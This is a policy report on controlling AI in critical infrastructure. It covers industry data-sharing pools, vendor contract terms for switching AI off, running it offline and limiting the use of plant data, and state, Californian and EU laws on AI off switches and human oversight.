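Some operators already share data voluntarily, mostly for security. Dragos runs Neighborhood Keeper, a free, optional service for customers of its monitoring platform, developed with funding from the US Department of Energy. According to Dragos' *Neighborhood Keeper*, when sensors on a plant's network detect something, only anonymised findings leave the site. Members receive alerts about what others are seeing and how common it is. They can also ask each other for help anonymously, but anyone who answers must give their name. The NSA and CISA have had access to US customers' shared information since 2022, as Dragos announced.

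The design avoids a central store of raw data, which an intruder could steal and which may conflict with rules on sensitive grid information. Dragos calls the shared data anonymous, but the U.S. Department of Energy says members share it "pseudonymously". If a member's pseudonym stays the same, someone can follow that member over time, and Ravi's work on masked power plants showed how a pattern of activity can identify its owner.

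Members may also be helping to train AI. Dragos promises in *Building AI for OT Security* not to train shared models on identifiable customer data, which leaves room to train them on anonymised data. It says tuning for one customer stays within that customer's deployment. Small utilities have a further reason to join, because those in the US and Canada with annual revenue under $100 million can get the platform free, and Dragos staff then analyse their telemetry. A small water company gets expert help it could not otherwise afford, but Dragos sees more than its anonymised findings.

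In September 2025, Siemens announced an alliance to pool data for training a shared industrial model (Siemens, 2025). Its members include the machine-tool makers Trumpf, Grob and Heller, the engineering group Voith and a laboratory at RWTH Aachen University. Members contribute anonymised engineering, manufacturing and machine data. Siemens plans to use the model for tasks such as writing machine-tool programs and predicting maintenance needs. The announcement does not state who will own the model or whether members will get it on better terms than other customers. Most members build machines rather than run them, so a factory that sends readings to its machine's maker should ask whether those readings could end up in the pool.

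The Open Power AI Consortium, founded by the US research institute EPRI, asks less of its members, who can choose whether to contribute data, money, expertise or just time in meetings. By June 2026 it had more than 250 members, including over 120 utilities and energy companies, according to Bolo AI (2026), a software company that had just joined. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium* lists shared datasets, code and models for the power industry among the consortium's aims. EPRI, Nvidia and the start-up Articul8 were training its first models on EPRI's own engineering library, according to NVIDIA, so the models didn't depend on members' plant data. Such a library, like the public documents behind the search tool at Diablo Canyon, can teach a model the language of an industry but can't replace sensor records of pumps that failed.

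### Who owns the improvement, and who gets it

An operator can own all the data it produces and still have no claim to a model that a vendor trains on it. Dragos, for example, tells customers that they own their data, but that does not settle who owns a detection method learned from it. Operators have to agree on ownership by contract, preferably before training starts, because a model is hard to divide afterwards.

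Paying plants by the volume of data they share would be simple, but one well-recorded pump failure may be worth more than a year of normal readings. The vendor could instead train the model with and without each plant's data and pay for the difference in accuracy. This is practical for small models, but if two plants have recorded the same failure, removing either plant's data makes little difference, so both datasets appear worthless.

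*Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, an article by the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, proposes a continuing negotiation instead, in which data owners can decide which AI outputs their data supports and to what degree. The article doesn't describe any infrastructure operator doing this yet. Approximate unlearning, which tries to remove data's influence from a model without fully retraining it, is too unreliable for an owner to withdraw support from an ordinary trained model at will.

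A plant that refuses to share its data can still benefit if the vendor sells the shared model to everyone. The test engines in the jet-engine experiment belonged to none of the ten sites, so the federated results estimate how well the model would work for a buyer with similar engines that contributed no data. A buyer with unusual equipment would get worse results, as Penmanshiel did, but could make up some of the difference by tuning the model on site.

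The plants with the most data have the least reason to join. In the hardest jet-engine dataset, the best site's error was 20.0 flights when it trained alone and 20.4 with the federated model. According to the wind study, some participants may also lack an incentive to take part. If twenty plants have each recorded two failures, one that withholds its data still gets a model trained on the other 38 failures, but if all twenty withhold theirs, each has only its own two to train on.

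A vendor could discourage this by selling the shared model only to contributors, or by charging others more. But when faults endanger the public, either policy would penalise the refusing operator's customers, who had no part in the decision. The vendor can at least warn every operator that a certain pump tends to fail in a certain way, without sharing a model or naming any plant.

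## How can a contract secure these controls?

The vendor normally writes the first draft of the contract for an AI product. The operator can accept it, negotiate changes or buy elsewhere. The changes the operator needs depend on what the vendor's standard terms already promise about switching the AI off, running it offline and using plant data.

### What vendors promise now

Three makers of control systems or supervisory software have terms that mention AI: Rockwell Automation's *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (April 2026), AVEVA's *Industrial AI Assistant Service Description* (21 April 2026) and Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (August 2026). Three OT security firms have similar terms: Dragos' *Offering Descriptions* (7 May 2026), Nozomi Networks' *Responsible AI Disclaimer* (6 January 2025) and Claroty's *End User License Agreement* (11 August 2023). In the tables below,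 "silent" means that the document does not mention the point, though the vendor's manuals or other contracts may cover it.

| Vendor | How it discloses AI | Switching AI off | Running AI offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Automation | Warns that some AI features use other firms' models | Silent | Silent on AI, though some software runs on site |
| Siemens | Applies the terms to services that it identifies as AI | Silent | Silent |
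| AVEVA | Names Microsoft and OpenAI as the firms behind its assistant | Silent, though customers can decline to use it | Silent; describes a cloud service |
| Dragos | Labels its language-model features | The customer enables the Analyst Assistant and decides who can use it | The main platform can run on site; silent on the assistant |
| Nozomi Networks | Promises transparency but lists no features | Silent | The customer can choose local processing |
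| Claroty | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The same documents differ more on data:

| Vendor | Can customer data improve products for others? | How the customer agrees or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Automation | Yes, and the vendor need not anonymise it first | Agrees by using the software; silent on opting out, except for mobile robots |
| Siemens | Yes, if the vendor aggregates what it draws from customer content | Agrees by accepting the terms; silent on opting out |
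| AVEVA | Not by training large language models; silent on other models | Silent |
| Dragos | The vendor may use the assistant's inputs and outputs for "improvement purposes", but not to train other firms' generative models | Agrees by enabling the assistant |
| Nozomi Networks | No | Unclear, because of a stray reference to consent |
| Claroty | Yes, for "any purpose", if the information comes from use of the product and is not personal | Agrees by using the product; silent on opting out |

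Of these vendors, only Dragos mentions a way to switch an AI function off. None of the other five states how long its AI will run without a connection.

Nozomi Networks makes the clearest promise on data, which is that it does not train or fine-tune models on customer data or share that data between customers. But a later passage rules out training "without such consent", and the document describes no consent procedure. The local processing option is a setting in Vantage, which Nozomi lists as its cloud product. So an operator should ask whether the promise that no data leaves "their environment" refers to the plant or to the customer's cloud account.

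A vendor's publicity can differ from its contract. In a public article, Dragos describes participation in Neighborhood Keeper, its pool of security findings, as opt-in, but under the 2026 terms it enrols customers of its hosted software automatically, and those that don't want to take part must decline in writing. Only the customer holds the key that links its data to its name, which limits the harm, but an operator that read only the article would not know it needed to decline.

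Seequent's *Data Consent Terms* (2025) come closer to real consent, because they are for Bentley customers who wish to contribute data for training. (Bentley, an engineering software company, owns Seequent.) But the terms are also part of Seequent's product terms, so a customer should confirm that contributing data requires a separate decision.

The terms AVEVA sets for its own suppliers are a better model for operators. Under its *Standard AI Terms*, dated 11 June 2026, a supplier needs written approval before it uses AI in its work for AVEVA, may not train on AVEVA's data, and may not exclude AI from its ordinary liability. AVEVA, however, sells its own AI assistant "as is", without warranty or technical support. The supplier terms are opening positions, and some suppliers presumably negotiate them down, but an operator can borrow the wording.

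### Definitions

A promise about AI covers only what the contract defines as AI. Siemens applies its AI terms to services it identifies as AI, so a feature without that label falls outside them. Rockwell Automation defines AI as systems that can generate output from user input, which fits a chatbot better than an anomaly detector that takes its input from sensors. AVEVA promises not to train large language models on customer data, but most AI in OT consists of predictive models. An operator's contract should cover any part of the product whose output comes from a trained model, whatever the vendor calls it.

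The contract should define "plant data" as everything the operator's equipment and staff produce, including network diagrams, control logic and the questions staff type into an assistant. It should also define "derived data" as anything the vendor calculates or generates from plant data, such as averages, synthetic records and model parameters. Without the second definition, a vendor could delete a year of flow readings but keep the hourly averages, which contain most of what an attacker would want.

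A contract that bars only "training" in the technical sense is too narrow. The vendor could comply and still use plant data to test a new model, choose alarm thresholds for other customers or write rules for a conventional detector. AVEVA covers most of these uses by also barring its suppliers from using its data to improve, enhance or build any AI.

### Knowing what is in the product

A software bill of materials may name the program that runs a model without revealing much about the model. CISA and its co-authors say the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, and they refer readers to a paper by the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group for possible additions. An AI bill of materials adds details of the models. For a chlorine-dosing product, it might list:

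- the model's name, version and developer
- where inference takes place, and which outside services it needs
- what kinds of data the developer trained it on, and whether they include customers' data
- which functions of the product stop working without it

AVEVA requires suppliers of high-risk AI to provide documents that include the number of parameters, which engineers can use to estimate how much memory an on-site copy would need. Pillsbury says bills of materials for AI are becoming a common requirement in US and international frameworks. A bill of materials is only as reliable as the vendor that writes it, and each release makes it out of date, so the contract should require a new one each time.

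A contract for an AI assistant should specify the model and where it will run. OEM Magazine's *Rockwell Automation’s FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* describes an assistant that helps engineers write control programs in Rockwell's design software. It runs in a web browser, uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and receives new capabilities continuously. According to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Rockwell Automation to Advance Industrial Intelligence Through Edge-Based Generative AI* (2025), Rockwell has also adapted a small Nvidia model for the same software, and this model can run on modest hardware near the equipment. An operator that orders "the assistant" without naming the model could get either one. Rockwell tuned the small model with data used by the first assistant, so an operator should also ask whether that data included customers' control programs.

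A software update can also add AI functions. Rockwell Automation and Dragos install updates to their cloud software but leave customers to install updates to on-site software, so a customer with on-site software can at least delay a new AI function. Rockwell promises only to make reasonable efforts to notify paying customers of material changes. Nozomi Networks promises to notify affected customers but sets no deadline, so the notice could come after the change.

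Operators need enough notice to test changes, perhaps 60 days, and new AI functions should stay off until the operator turns them on. The contract should require the vendor to supply security fixes that work with the new functions off. Otherwise, a vendor could put an urgent fix and a new model in the same release, and the operator would have to choose between leaving a known weakness unfixed and running an untested model.

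### The right to switch off and disconnect

The contract needs to list the product's AI functions and the exact action that counts as "off" for each one. It should also name the functions that must keep working when the AI is off. A dosing controller, for example, should still accept settings from staff, raise alarms and record what it does.

Switching off the AI should not void the operator's warranty. Rockwell Automation voids its warranty if a customer tries to modify the software in any way, so an operator should have the vendor confirm that using the off switch, or blocking the AI's commands in another controller, does not count as modification.

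Some loss of support is reasonable when an operator uses these controls. Rockwell's mobile robots send operating data to the company over a data link. A customer may refuse the link, but has to accept that this weakens Rockwell's support and its assurances about uptime and productivity. Technicians can't diagnose a fault from logs they haven't received. Rockwell also lets these customers email the data, and an operator could ask for the same arrangement with other products. While the AI is off, a vendor can fairly suspend a guarantee of energy savings, but it should still repair the pump controller.

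The contract should state how many days the AI must be able to run offline, and cover everything that can expire, including licences, logins and security certificates. To last through a 90-day isolation, the licence in the earlier example would need a grace period of at least 90 days instead of 30.

A high target for cloud availability is no substitute for being able to run the AI offline. Rockwell's standard target for its cloud services is 99.9% a month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. But the target excludes downtime caused by maintenance, telecoms failures and faults in other vendors' products, which are among the most likely reasons for a plant to lose its AI. If Rockwell misses the target two months in a row, the customer's only remedy is to cancel and get back the unused part of its fees.

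### A data-use clause and three loopholes

A short clause on plant data might read:

> The vendor may use plant data and derived data only to run and support the functions the operator has ordered, and only for that operator. It may not use either to train, test or improve anything that other customers use, even after removing names or combining the data with other data. The vendor must bind its subcontractors to the same limits and is liable for their breaches. This clause overrides every other term between the parties, including terms that staff accept online, and continues after the contract ends. Only a signed document that names this clause can change it.

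Many vendors reserve the right to use data "to improve our services". Rockwell Automation lists improving its products among the permitted uses of customer data, and a vendor could argue that training a shared model is improvement. The draft prevents this by barring the vendor from using an operator's data to improve anything other customers use. Read strictly, it also stops the vendor from using one operator's error log to fix a bug for everyone, which would make every customer's software worse. The parties could therefore add an exception for correcting software faults without training a model.

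Aggregated data is the second loophole. Siemens may use information drawn from customer content to improve its products once it has combined that information with other data and made the original unidentifiable. Claroty's right to use aggregated information is broader. In the draft, derived data has the same protection as the original, so the operator can't join a useful data pool, such as one for security alerts, without signing an exception. A good exception would specify the data, the purpose, the model and an end date.

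The third loophole is that someone can accept changed terms by clicking a button. An engineer may have to accept new terms to use a new AI feature, and downloading or using Rockwell's software counts as acceptance. Siemens' *Digital Services Supplemental Terms* bar changes that materially harm a customer's rights during a subscription, but this limit does not apply to terms for new features. An AI function added in an update is a new feature, so it could come with its own rules on data.

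The draft clause overrides such terms only if the operator puts it in a document that outranks them, and each vendor ranks its documents differently. Rockwell Automation rejects extra terms in a customer's purchase order. Its own order form outranks the general agreement, except for mobile robots and an image-analysis product called VisionAI, whose special terms prevail. In the VisionAI terms, Rockwell claims ownership of the product's performance data and the right to use it for machine learning. Siemens gives priority to its AI terms unless an order or signed amendment expressly overrides them. At Dragos, the product description prevails even over a negotiated, signed agreement. The operator's lawyers therefore have to find a document that outranks each vendor's terms and name the terms that the clause replaces.

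An integrator's promise that nobody will train on plant data may not be enough either. Rockwell does not allow resellers or integrators to change its agreement, so the promise binds only the integrator. AVEVA handles this by making each supplier responsible for the AI companies it relies on and requiring evidence that their contracts are at least as protective. A water company could ask the same of its integrator, though a small integrator may have no more influence over Rockwell than the water company does.

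### Audit, deletion, remedies and exit

AVEVA's demands as a customer and Rockwell's terms as a vendor are close to opposite ends of a negotiation:

| Point | What AVEVA demands from suppliers | What Rockwell Automation offers customers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | AVEVA or an outside auditor may inspect the supplier's compliance | Rockwell may audit the customer |
| Logs | The supplier keeps records of the AI's use for at least six months and hands them over on request | Silent |
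| Deletion | Within 30 days of the contract's end, with a certificate signed by an officer of the company | The customer has 10 days to download its cloud data, after which Rockwell may delete it |
| Liability | No limit if the supplier misuses data | At most the past 12 months' licence fees |
| Exit | Immediate, if the supplier wants to change a third party's AI model | 60 days' notice, with subscription fees normally due to the end of the term |

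AVEVA's deletion rule covers logs, backups and parts of models, but only as far as is technically feasible. That exception matters because it is hard to remove data from a trained model without retraining it. A stronger clause would require the vendor to retrain or withdraw any shared model it had wrongly trained on plant data. Rockwell's terms let Rockwell keep using anonymised and statistical data after the contract ends.

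A cap on liability can make a promise almost worthless. Suppose a water company pays $30,000 a year for dosing software, and a faulty AI function forces it to flush its mains at a cost of $600,000. Under Rockwell's cap, the company could recover at most $30,000, or 5% of its loss. It might recover nothing, because Rockwell also excludes indirect losses such as business interruption.

Before negotiating other terms, operators should check whether the contract bars their intended use and, if it does, get written consent for that use. Rockwell bars the use of its software where a failure could cause death, injury or severe damage, unless the company has reviewed the specific installation and agreed in writing. Chlorine dosing could well fall under this ban. An operator that goes ahead without consent would have to cover Rockwell's losses from any accident. Archived terms for a Honeywell cloud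 service also barred customers from using it for critical control (Honeywell, 2024).

Compensation is a poor remedy for misuse of data because the harm from a leaked network diagram is hard to price. The operator benefits more from the right to cancel at once, get a refund and have the vendor withdraw the model. It can also withhold the final instalment until the product passes its tests.

To leave a vendor, an operator must be able to move its records and settings to another product. AVEVA's suppliers must hand these over in a machine-readable format within 30 days of a request. Siemens' terms could make a move harder because they bar customers from using Siemens' AI services or documentation to train, or even configure, another company's AI. An engineer who consults a Siemens manual while setting up a rival's dosing model might breach that rule, so an operator should ask for an exception.

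### Checking that a promise holds

Industrial buyers usually test equipment at the vendor's premises before delivery and again at the site before they accept it. The contract can add tests in which engineers switch off each AI function and check that the named core functions still work, then restart the equipment, install an update and check again. To test the offline period, they disconnect a copy of the system and set its clock forward by the promised number of days.

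The contract should expressly allow the operator to test these controls, including by comparing performance with and without the AI. Rockwell prohibits customers from using its software for benchmarking, and a vendor might argue that such a comparison counts as benchmarking. Claroty bars customers from disclosing benchmark results without permission, which makes it harder for small utilities to share the work of testing.

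Once the product is in use, the operator can record its network traffic. This would reveal a function that contacts the vendor when it is supposed to be off, a connection to an undeclared company, or a sudden large transfer. But most products encrypt the contents of their traffic, and plant readings are too small to stand out by volume. Fifty sensors read every 15 minutes produce 4,800 readings a day, or about 38 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. That could easily go unnoticed in a product that normally sends 2 megabytes of status reports. To see the contents, the operator can ask the vendor for an unencrypted copy of everything the product sends, or route the traffic through a computer that decrypts and inspects it.

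Short tests can also miss rare events. If a product uploads data once every 90 days, a 30-day recording that starts on a random day has a one-in-three chance of catching an upload. The operator also has to repeat the tests after each update, because the results apply only to the version tested.

Neither kind of test can detect what the vendor does with data it is entitled to receive. A vendor may need vibration readings to predict pump failures, and the traffic looks the same whether it deletes them afterwards or trains a shared model on them. Membership inference might reveal the training, but it is unreliable if the model learned from a large pool of data. An audit of the vendor's training records is better, though the auditor still has to trust that the records are complete. It is safer not to send the most sensitive data at all.

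### "Secure by Demand" and model contract language

Operators do not have to write their requirements from nothing. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), which the agency published on 13 January 2025 with 11 partners, including the US Environmental Protection Agency and a department of the European Commission, is a guide to buying OT products. It sets out 12 things to look for, with questions to put to manufacturers. None is specific to AI, but several bear on the three controls:

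| Control | What the guide tells buyers to look for | What an AI contract has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Full autonomy over maintenance and changes, including patches that the owner controls | A right to disable each AI function |
| Running offline | No unnecessary dependence on the vendor, and critical processes that continue when a security certificate expires | A number of days, and a licence that lasts as long |
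| Plant data | Minimal sharing, and an answer on whether the product shares or sells data | A rule on training |

The guide says buyers should ask whether they may add security products such as firewalls, data diodes and continuous monitoring without losing warranty cover. This matters for verification because, if the vendor says no, the operator can't check the product's traffic without risking its warranty. The guide also advises buyers to prefer products that work with open standards, which make it easier to replace one vendor's equipment with another's.

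CISA (2025) later condensed the guide into a short table of questions, and WaterISAC's *Secure by Demand* (2025) brought it to water utilities' attention the day after its release. An operator can make a vendor's written answers to these questions binding by attaching them to the contract and making them part of it. Power companies can also start from the model procurement language of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned electric companies. This language covers general supplier security, such as notice of breaches and control of remote access, and an operator could add AI clauses to it.

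CISA and its partners acknowledge that operators bear most of the cost of securing OT, although manufacturers are better placed to fix their products. They expect demand from buyers to encourage better products, but that depends on buyers being able to refuse a purchase.

### Bargaining power

Even a large city can find it hard to switch vendors, which leaves its vendor little reason to give way over one contract clause. According to a City of San Diego document, three of the city's water treatment plants run on the same proprietary control software, now sold by AVEVA. The software collects data from hundreds and perhaps thousands of sensors and controllers. To replace it, the city would have to reconnect and test all of them while the plants kept supplying water.

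Operators have the most influence before they buy. If a controller lasts 20 years and its software subscription runs for three, the operator will face six renewals, each when replacing the equipment costs more than accepting new terms. Before buying, the operator should therefore negotiate the data clause, the off switch and a limit on price increases for the whole life of the equipment. Security monitoring is easier to replace than a control system because pumps don't depend on it, so an operator can bargain harder over that contract.

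The cost of negotiating is a further problem for small utilities. If lawyers charge $20,000 to revise a contract worth $30,000 a year, most small utilities will sign the standard terms. If forty utilities negotiated together, each would pay $500, and their combined contract would be worth $1.2 million a year. They could also share the cost of testing each new release. Joint purchasing works best if the members can agree on one configuration, which is difficult when their plants differ in age and existing equipment.

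Vendors have some good reasons to refuse these controls. Each off switch adds to the number of versions a vendor has to test. Six AI functions that customers can turn on or off separately produce 64 combinations, or 128 if each has to work both online and offline. A vendor could instead offer three tested settings: everything on, advice only and everything off. Online and offline versions of each would bring the total to six. Operators would lose some flexibility, but the vendor would have tested every combination they could use.

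Liability is another reason. If an operator turns off a model that would have detected a failing pump, the vendor won't want to pay for the damage. It can fairly ask the operator to accept responsibility for that decision, as long as the vendor stays responsible for the equipment's other functions. A vendor may also be unable to promise more than its own suppliers do. Rockwell reserves the right to change its charges for AI features at 30 days' notice when an outside provider's costs change. A company that can't fix the price of another firm's model is unlikely to guarantee that the model will be available for 20 years.

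A utility that can win only one concession should usually choose the limit on how the vendor uses plant data. It can often block the AI's commands with its own controller, without a contractual right to switch the AI off, and it can test offline operation before it buys. But its own equipment can't control what the vendor does with plant data that has left the site.

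## Does the law require an off switch?

A law could guarantee every operator an off switch, including small utilities that can't negotiate one themselves. The European Union has passed such a law, but its duties for infrastructure AI don't apply until December 2027 and cover only some products. Montana's legislature considered a similar duty and dropped it, and two California bills on human oversight failed. Some older safety rules don't mention AI but already require operators to cope when their main control systems fail.

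### Montana's shutdown duty and what replaced it

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), or SB 212, is mainly a limit on government. It protects the private use of computers, software and AI for lawful purposes, and state and local bodies may restrict that use only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. As Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced it in January 2025, the bill also placed duties on anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure. The version that the Montana Legislature enacted is much weaker:

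| Point | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility, in whole or in part | Only "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |
| Switching off | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No duty |
| Effects of a full shutdown | The operator must consider the disruption, as appropriate | No duty |
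| Fallback | A fallback mechanism and a plan to keep the facility running without the AI | No duty |
| Review and testing | The operator reviews its risk management policy every year and tests it | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback and the plan | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework; the operator writes it after deploying the AI |

The original fallback duty was at least as valuable as the switch. It would have required a water company to make and test a plan for running its works without the dosing model. Under the enacted text, the company can start using the model before it writes a policy.

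A careful operator might still install an off switch, because one of the frameworks the law mentions, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But the operator only has to consider the framework, and a plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. The law doesn't name a regulator to check the policy or set a penalty for failing to write one.

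The law also does not define "consequential decision", so it is unclear which AI it covers. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. By that definition, a chlorine dose would not count, even though it affects everyone who drinks the water. A court might reject that reading because it would leave the section on infrastructure control covering almost nothing. The law more clearly excludes cybersecurity tools, databases, systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content.

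Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed the shutdown duty, according to the Montana Legislature's published copy, which includes no reason for the change. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Act on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes Zolnikov blaming "fear-mongering" for the direction of most states' AI laws, but he was speaking about regulation in general.

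The amendment could also make it harder to require a switch later. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI control and return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling government interest. The enacted law instead lists having a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana agency could still order utilities to install off switches. But if a utility sued, the agency would have to persuade a court that the interest was compelling.

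### Accounts that still report a shutdown duty

Two sources on the Montana law may mislead readers. Montana Free Press' bill tracker page, *Senate Bill 212* (2025), shows the Act as signed but still has a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025) also describes the shutdown provision and lists the bill as under deliberation.

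Boeh (2025) repeats the mistake in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, which said four months after the signing that the law requires override mechanisms and annual reviews. Those requirements were in the introduced bill but are not in the Act. The text in force, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), contains only the duty to write a policy.

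### Which version other states copied

Bills in Ohio, Virginia and South Carolina follow the enacted version, but none has become law. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* repeats an apparent typing error from Montana's law, which cites the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 as "ISO/IEC 4200". Ohio's bill is somewhat stricter because it requires the operator's policy to conform to a recognised framework, not just consider one. A House committee approved an amended text on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

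The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026) would add an annual review and a yearly signed statement that the operator follows its policy. In return, an operator that complied would be protected from some state-law claims if its AI failed. For example, a factory that lost a week's production because of a water company's faulty dosing model might be unable to recover its losses from the company. The protection would not cover injuries, deaths or gross negligence. The bill applies only to AI that controls a facility "without contemporaneous human oversight", so an operator could avoid its requirements by assigning someone to watch a screen. In February, a House committee postponed the bill until the next session, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1521* (2026).

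The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would also require a risk management policy, and was still in a House committee in March 2026. New Hampshire's bill would have protected the right to compute, but it went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). The *Right to Compute Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, puts no duty on operators. The model bill mentions risk management policies only as an example of something a government has a compelling interest in requiring.

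Supporters of these laws can accept a required off switch. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute write that lawmakers can require human override mechanisms for AI in critical infrastructure without undermining the broader right to compute. A state could therefore adopt Montana's original bill, including the duty, without violating the principle its advocates set out.

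### California's bill on state agencies

California's legislators focused on having people approve what an AI does. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote both of the state's bills. The first, SB 833, would have applied to state agencies that run critical infrastructure or control access to it. It would have covered the state's own canals and pumps, for example, but not a private electricity company.

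Each agency would have had to ensure that a person monitored the AI in real time and approved every action in advance. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", they could review the AI's actions periodically instead. That exception would probably have covered most AI that controls equipment. The cooling AI described earlier sent new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At two minutes per check, a person would spend 9.6 hours a day approving them. The bill set no minimum frequency for the periodic reviews and did not separately require a way to switch the AI off.

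The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Critical infrastructure* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the bill. The campaign group Oakland Privacy supported it because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Technology companies, led by the trade group TechNet, mainly objected to a separate requirement to report AI incidents to the state. They said the reports could expose trade secrets and give attackers a new target. McNerney agreed to remove that requirement.

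The committee also noticed how little the state knew about its own AI. The Department of Technology had surveyed 204 state bodies, and all 198 that replied said they used no high-risk automated decision systems. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI by agencies that manage infrastructure. Part of the explanation may be that the survey's definition covered decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to housing or credit, so an agency that used AI to run pumps could truthfully answer no.

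The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to none, but the bill stalled in the Assembly. CalMatters' *SB 833* shows that a committee held it on 13 August 2026.

### California's bill on electricity and gas utilities

McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026 as a second try, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026) in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. This bill covered electricity and gas utilities, and its first version did include an override. Utilities would have needed a process by which qualified staff could override or change the output of any automated decision system. For high-risk systems, the bill went much further:

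- A person had to approve each output, and a licensed engineer had to approve engineering decisions.
- The system could not carry out actions or update records by itself.
- The utility had to test the system for 18 months, with people approving every change, before using it in operations.
- The utility had to file a safety plan with its regulator first.

*Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), the analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, found that the bill's definition of an automated decision system included equipment that utilities have used for years and that contains no AI. A recloser, for example, cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. Some gas pipelines have valves that close automatically when the pressure changes or an earthquake strikes. Both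 kinds of device are useful because they act before a person could. The committee's staff warned that the approval rule might prevent utilities from using them, and that the bill didn't say whether existing equipment would have to go through the 18 months of testing.

The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities. Six labour organisations sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that AI can make dangerous mistakes, and that the state also had to protect power workers from losing their jobs. The first version required utilities to give unions 180 days' notice before introducing a system that affected their members' work. Both sides had money at stake as well as safety, since requiring human approval preserves jobs and adds to utilities' costs.

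The staff's objections applied much more to the approval and testing rules than to the override. California's electricity companies already turn off automatic reclosing on some lines in the fire season, because restoring power to a fallen line can start a fire. Requiring them to be able to turn it off would therefore have added little burden, but having to approve each action a recloser takes would have made its automatic function useless.

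The amendments nevertheless kept human approval and dropped the override. By May, the bill instructed the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities, to set standards for AI by January 2028. The standards had to include human approval of any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) lists no override duty among the required standards, though the commission could have added one. It could also have banned a model it found would harm safe, reliable or affordable service.

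The new version still had opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that even the narrower term "artificial intelligence model" could cover power plant controls and outage management systems that utilities have relied on for decades. The Southern California Public Power Authority objected that publicly owned utilities would have to adopt a policy even if they used no AI. The analysis estimated the commission's costs at the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which customers would pay in their bills.

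Three Senate committees approved the bill, but McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, before the full Senate voted. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows no later action. California's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, so reviving either proposal would require a new bill.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires vendors of "high-risk" AI to provide an off switch. For infrastructure, Annex III limits this category to AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list omits wastewater. It also omits railways, because the EU regulates them under separate product rules.

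Under Article 14, the provider, normally the vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The staff in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the vendor some room to argue about what a particular product needs.

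The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer, which at a water works is normally the water company. The two share the work as follows:

| Task | Vendor (provider) | Water company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping the AI | Builds it in where technically feasible, or specifies what the deployer must set up | Sets up the measures that the vendor specifies |
| People | Explains the oversight measures in the instructions | Assigns staff with the competence, training and authority to use them |
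| Signs of danger | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use and informs the vendor and the authorities |
| Logs | Designs the system to record events | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

Under the duty to suspend use, the water company must stop using the AI if it has reason to think the AI presents a risk to health or safety, even if nobody can run the works without it. This makes fallback control a legal concern as well as a practical one. Yet Article 14 covers bringing the AI to a safe halt and does not require the water supply to continue. Article 15 of the Act comes closer by allowing vendors to use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but it does not require them to do so.

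An operator can also become a provider if it builds its own high-risk system or changes a vendor's system so much that the original safety assessment no longer holds. A water company that retrains a dosing model on site should ask the vendor whether the assessment allowed for retraining. If it didn't, the company could become responsible for the stop function and the provider's other duties.

### Which products fall outside

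The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, or protect people and property, and that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Applied to a water works, the two passages give these results:

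| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that monitors water pressure to prevent burst mains | Probably | The preamble gives pressure monitoring as an example |
| Model that sets the chlorine dose | Unclear | A failure endangers health, but dosing is part of how the works functions |
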